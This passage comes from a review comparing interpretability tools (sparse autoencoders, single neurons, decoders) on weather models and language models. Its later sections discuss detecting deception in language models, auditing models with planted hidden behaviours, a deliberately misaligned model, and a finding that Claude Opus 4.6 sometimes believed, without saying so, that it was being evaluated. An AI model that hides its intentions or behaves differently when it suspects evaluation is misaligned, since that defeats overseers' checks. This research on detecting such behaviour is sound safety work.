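A probe for pressure can use any direction that predicts pressure, even one that has no effect on the forecast, while the decoder responds only to directions that affect the forecast. In the example at the start of this section, a probe would find the soil moisture in b, but the decoder would return 3a whatever the value of b. The decoder also produces every forecast variable at once, so researchers can check whether the wind and pressure at a given layer are consistent with each other.

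The protection is incomplete before the last layer, because a translator can draw on information that the later layers would have ignored.

Beylich and colleagues used the decoded maps to test for geostrophic balance. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow almost parallel to the lines of equal pressure, because the Coriolis force nearly offsets the pressure force. The researchers split the wind into a part that satisfies this balance exactly and a remainder, then computed

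r = average speed of the remainder / average speed of the balanced part

For weather patterns larger than about 1,000 km, r was at most about 0.2 from the earliest layers onward in GraphCast and Aurora. In ArchesWeather, it began at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in the final stage. For smaller patterns, r fell by about 30% during processing in all three models and ended close to its value in ERA5.

The early balance at large scales is less impressive for GraphCast than for Aurora, because GraphCast predicts the change over the next six hours and adds it to the current weather, whereas Aurora predicts the whole state directly. The current weather comes from ERA5 and is already nearly balanced, so even a poor estimate of the change would leave most of that balance intact.

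The improvement at small scales strengthens the doubt about the hurricane experiment. If GraphCast's layers bring smaller patterns closer to balance in an ordinary forecast, the layers after the edit could do the same for an altered storm.

In slides about the method, Beylich and colleagues note that it gives no direct access to interpretable features. A decoded map shows what the forecast would be at a given layer, but not which internal variables produced it. Combining the method with steering could help. Researchers could amplify GraphCast's cyclone feature at layer 8, then decode that layer and every later one. If the wind and pressure changed together from the start, the feature would probably contain the relationship between them. If they were out of balance at first and became balanced only over later layers, the balance would be the result of self-repair. Researchers would first need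 to check that the translators work on altered activations, because Beylich and colleagues fitted them to unaltered ones.

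## What these tests say about interpretability tools for language models

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mainly to understand language models, and some hope to use such tools to check whether a model intends to deceive its users. No instrument measures an intention to deceive, so it would help to know whether a tool that succeeds or fails on measurable quantities such as air pressure will do the same on concepts that nobody can measure.

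A fault in the SAE method itself should appear in both weather models and language models, mainly because the mathematics is the same. An SAE for GraphCast and one for a language model are both trained to minimize the error in reconstructing lists of numbers, whatever those numbers represent.

### Random dictionaries in language models

One such fault is that SAEs with random dictionaries match concepts almost as well as trained ones. Benson and colleagues tested for it on Earth embeddings because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had already reported it for language models. *Sanity Checks* trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 131,072 features on activations from Llama-3-8B, then compared them with three restricted versions. The first had a random, fixed dictionary, and the second had a random, fixed encoder. In the third, the dictionary could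 learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They used four measures. Reconstruction measures the share of variance explained. Interpretability measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts the feature's activity. Probing measures how accurately the best single feature identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Editing measures whether changing features can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about Paris.

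| Measure | Fully trained | Dictionary kept near its random start | Random dictionary | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Probing | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows come from different SAE designs and sparsity levels, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

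The third version comes closest to full training, but it is not really random. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Suppose a dictionary direction starts at r, and a useful direction t is perpendicular to it. Training can move the dictionary direction to

v = 0.8r + 0.6t

which stays within the limit and has a cosine of 0.6 with t. It can therefore learn a lot. The random dictionary is the stricter control. It does clearly worse at reconstruction and editing but equally well at probing, much as on Earth embeddings. The researchers attribute the probing result to chance matches in such large dictionaries, a problem that physical models share.

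They also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them for each example. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three directions, although it explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about one example in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of these directions and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones.

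If TopK had found exactly the most common 43% of directions, the rarest of them would have appeared in about 0.09% of examples. Cyclones cover only about 0.01% of GraphCast's mesh nodes, yet MacMillan and Ouellette found a good cyclone feature with TopK, possibly because cyclones change GraphCast's activations strongly, whereas the artificial features all had similar strengths. An SAE may therefore find a rare concept in a language model if the concept changes the activations strongly, but could easily miss a rare concept that changes them only weakly.

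### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the dictionary. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained TopK SAEs on both the original and the randomized models. They used a larger language model to score 100 features from each SAE with the same kind of description test.

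For the larger models, the descriptions predicted activity about as well with random weights as with trained ones. The scores fell to nearly chance only in a control that gave each token (word fragment) a new random vector every time it appeared. Randomized models process a given token consistently, which seems to be enough for a good score.

Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

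Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z is as sparse as before, so an SAE can still find it. Real layers are not purely linear, but in small experiments random networks with nonlinear layers also produced sparse outputs.

Another measure did separate the trained models from the randomized ones. Features in later layers of the trained models were active on a wider variety of tokens, while most features in the randomized models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to describe but reveal little about what a model has learned. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

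As with the daily and seasonal cycles in a random GraphCast, simple properties of the input survived in an untrained network.

Chess is an exception. Heap and colleagues cite earlier research in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be sparse in the input, so a random network has less sparse structure to pass on. This failure may therefore depend on the data as well as the method.

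### How physical data differ from text

Sparse features represent temperature poorly because it has a value everywhere. Many language concepts, such as legal terminology, are absent from most passages, so temperature is a poor guide to how SAEs will handle them. Cyclones, burn scars and cornfields are better comparisons because they too are absent from most of the data.

Text has a counterpart to spatial autocorrelation, because sentences from the same document usually share a topic and an author. If a researcher trains a probe for dishonesty on some sentences and tests it on others from the same documents, the probe can score well by distinguishing the documents rather than detecting dishonesty. The remedy is to hold out whole documents, as researchers hold out whole blocks of land when they work with maps.

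The models also differ in size and architecture. GraphCast has about 37 million parameters, while Llama-3-8B has more than 200 times as many, and GraphCast passes information over a mesh instead of using a transformer's attention. Size can change the outcome of a test even within one model family. Heap and colleagues found that small randomized models had relatively low interpretability scores, but that the gap between randomized and trained models narrowed as size increased. GraphCast might therefore pass a control that a much larger network would fail. Architecture is a weaker objection, because the neutrino model PolarBERT and the models of planetary orbits are transformers.

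People who test Earth models also start with a list of variables to look for, such as NDVI and air pressure, so they can tell when a tool has missed one. Some language concepts also have reliable labels, including the programming language of a piece of code. For most others, researchers look at the passages that activate a feature and try to describe it. Benson and colleagues point out that a language model can help with this because it can read the passages, while the meaning of a pixel has to come from maps. A good score on an Earth model therefore shows that a feature matches an independent map, while a good score on a language model may show only that someone can describe the feature.

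### Are single neurons readable?

Comparing SAE features with single neurons is a useful test of whether results transfer to language models. GraphCast's best neuron for cyclones had an F1 of 0.01, compared with 0.48 for the best SAE feature. If that result applied to language models, researchers should prefer SAE features there too. Many have preferred them since 2023, when *Towards Monosemanticity*, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, presented SAE features as more monosemantic than the neurons of a small language model.

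In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata now argues that neurons are mostly understandable. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary audits suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, the typical neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

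Cammarata blames the earlier results on weak tools and old network designs. The last layer of InceptionV1, an image model, had almost no interpretable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts may have acquired them by association. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain either sequence of letters.

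Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. There is no independent reference for deciding that, whereas a cyclone mask at least defines what a detector has to find.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more quantitative evidence from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only some of its subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero increased prediction loss by only 2.9%. With random text as the comparison, written descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

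The cyclone results suggest caution about the 95%. Suppose a description is right 95% of the time both for passages where the neuron fires and for those where it doesn't, and the neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000. The formula used for cyclones then gives

F1 = 2 × 0.95 / (1 + 0.95 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.04

Most passages the description picked out would be false alarms. The description could still be accurate, but it would be a poor detector by the standard MacMillan and Ouellette applied to GraphCast's neurons.

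inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked the sparsity result on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has so many more neurons that the number it needs rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Understanding each neuron would still leave a researcher with a very large number of them to follow. This doesn't refute the 90% estimate, which concerns the meaning of neurons and not how many are needed.

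Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the answer "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

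### Why the neuron results can both be right

The studies use the word "neuron" for different parts of a network. In the language models, a neuron is a hidden unit inside a layer. It computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the list of activations that passes from layer to layer. In MacMillan and Ouellette's study, the neurons are the 512 entries of the list itself.

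This matters because the axes of the list, like those of an embedding, need not have any special meaning. Hidden units are different because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. GraphCast has hidden units inside its layers, and scoring those against the cyclone masks would be a fairer comparison.

The studies also address opposite questions. Cammarata starts with a neuron and asks whether it has one main job, while MacMillan and Ouellette start with cyclones and ask whether one neuron identifies them. Every neuron could have one main job even if cyclones involve hundreds of neurons, for low pressure, rotating winds, warm air and so on. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

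The cyclone result is therefore weak evidence against neurons in language models, and the language results don't show that GraphCast has a cyclone neuron. SAEs may also be more useful in one kind of model than the other. According to a summary of Cammarata's essay in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata found that SAEs mostly reproduced existing neurons. Researchers don't know whether GraphCast's cyclone feature copies a hidden unit.

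### Looking for an answer key

Some researchers who study single-cell biology models argue that science has established knowledge to check a model's features against, which language lacks. Single-cell models learn from the gene activity of millions of cells. After decades of laboratory work, biologists have databases of which genes act together and experimental results showing what happens when a gene is switched off. Researchers can compare a model's features with this knowledge, as they compare GraphCast's features with cyclone records.

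The argument is sound for grading, since biologists built the databases without using the networks. But the databases contain only known biology, so a feature that matches no entry could be a discovery, an artefact or an internal step with no biological name. Researchers who keep only the matches will mostly confirm what they already knew. The physical models have the same problem. PolarBERT's direction head was most sensitive overall to an axis that matched none of the validated physical features. Even a perfect database would test a tool only on biology, so the differences between biological data and text would still apply.

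For language models, researchers can create a partial answer key by training a known behaviour into a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested models with hidden behaviours, and examining neurons helped an auditor find them. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

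*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used a deliberately misaligned model in a similar way. In this method, one language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from it. AI agents with this tool investigated the misaligned model better than the comparison agents did. The tool's descriptions also suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated.

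Nobody had planted that belief, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no known answer to compare the descriptions with, and they looked for support from other methods. They had reason to seek it, because they had trained the tool to rebuild activations, not to write true descriptions.

A detector that works on planted deception may fail on deception that a model learned in some other way, just as the leaf-area direction derived from simulated forests gave wrong readings for real spruce.

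### Failures and successes do not count equally

Suppose a researcher thinks a tool has a 50% chance of being reliable. A reliable tool would recover a known variable 95% of the time, but an unreliable one would also do so 70% of the time, because the variable is easy to find. If the tool succeeds, the chance that it is reliable becomes

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) ≈ 58%

If it fails, the chance drops to 14%. The difference comes from how often an unreliable tool would pass:

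| Chance that an unreliable tool passes | Chance of reliability after a success | Chance of reliability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 14% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |

Controls such as random dictionaries and location-only probes show how easy a test is to pass, and a test is much more informative when they fail it.

A tool's failure to find a variable counts against it only if the network contains that variable, which is uncertain for atmospheric blocking in GraphCast. A researcher could first check whether a linear probe can predict the variable on new data. If it can and the SAE has no matching feature, the SAE has missed information that was available in the network. Some causes of error also apply to language models, such as chance matches in a large dictionary and features that change with the random seed, but others, such as shadows in spruce forests, do not.

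A success is harder to carry over to language models, because a tool can be reliable for one concept and not for another. A feature that is active when a language model gives deceptive answers might represent an intention to deceive, but it might also represent the topic of lying, a fictional character who lies, or a false statement. These often occur together, as greenness and leaf water do, but nobody knows how to change a model's intention without changing anything else about its answer.

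*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives. Researchers could test a supposed deception feature on honest discussions of lying, fiction with dishonest characters, and the model's unintentional mistakes. The label would be wrong if the feature were active on all of these. If it were active on none, the label would be more plausible, but the test would rule out only those alternatives.

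Finding no deception feature would be even weaker evidence. In the artificial data, even the best SAE missed more than half of the known features when some were rare, and most of those it missed were rare. Researchers used labels to discover that GraphCast's dictionaries lacked a good blocking feature, but they would have no labels for an unknown form of deception.
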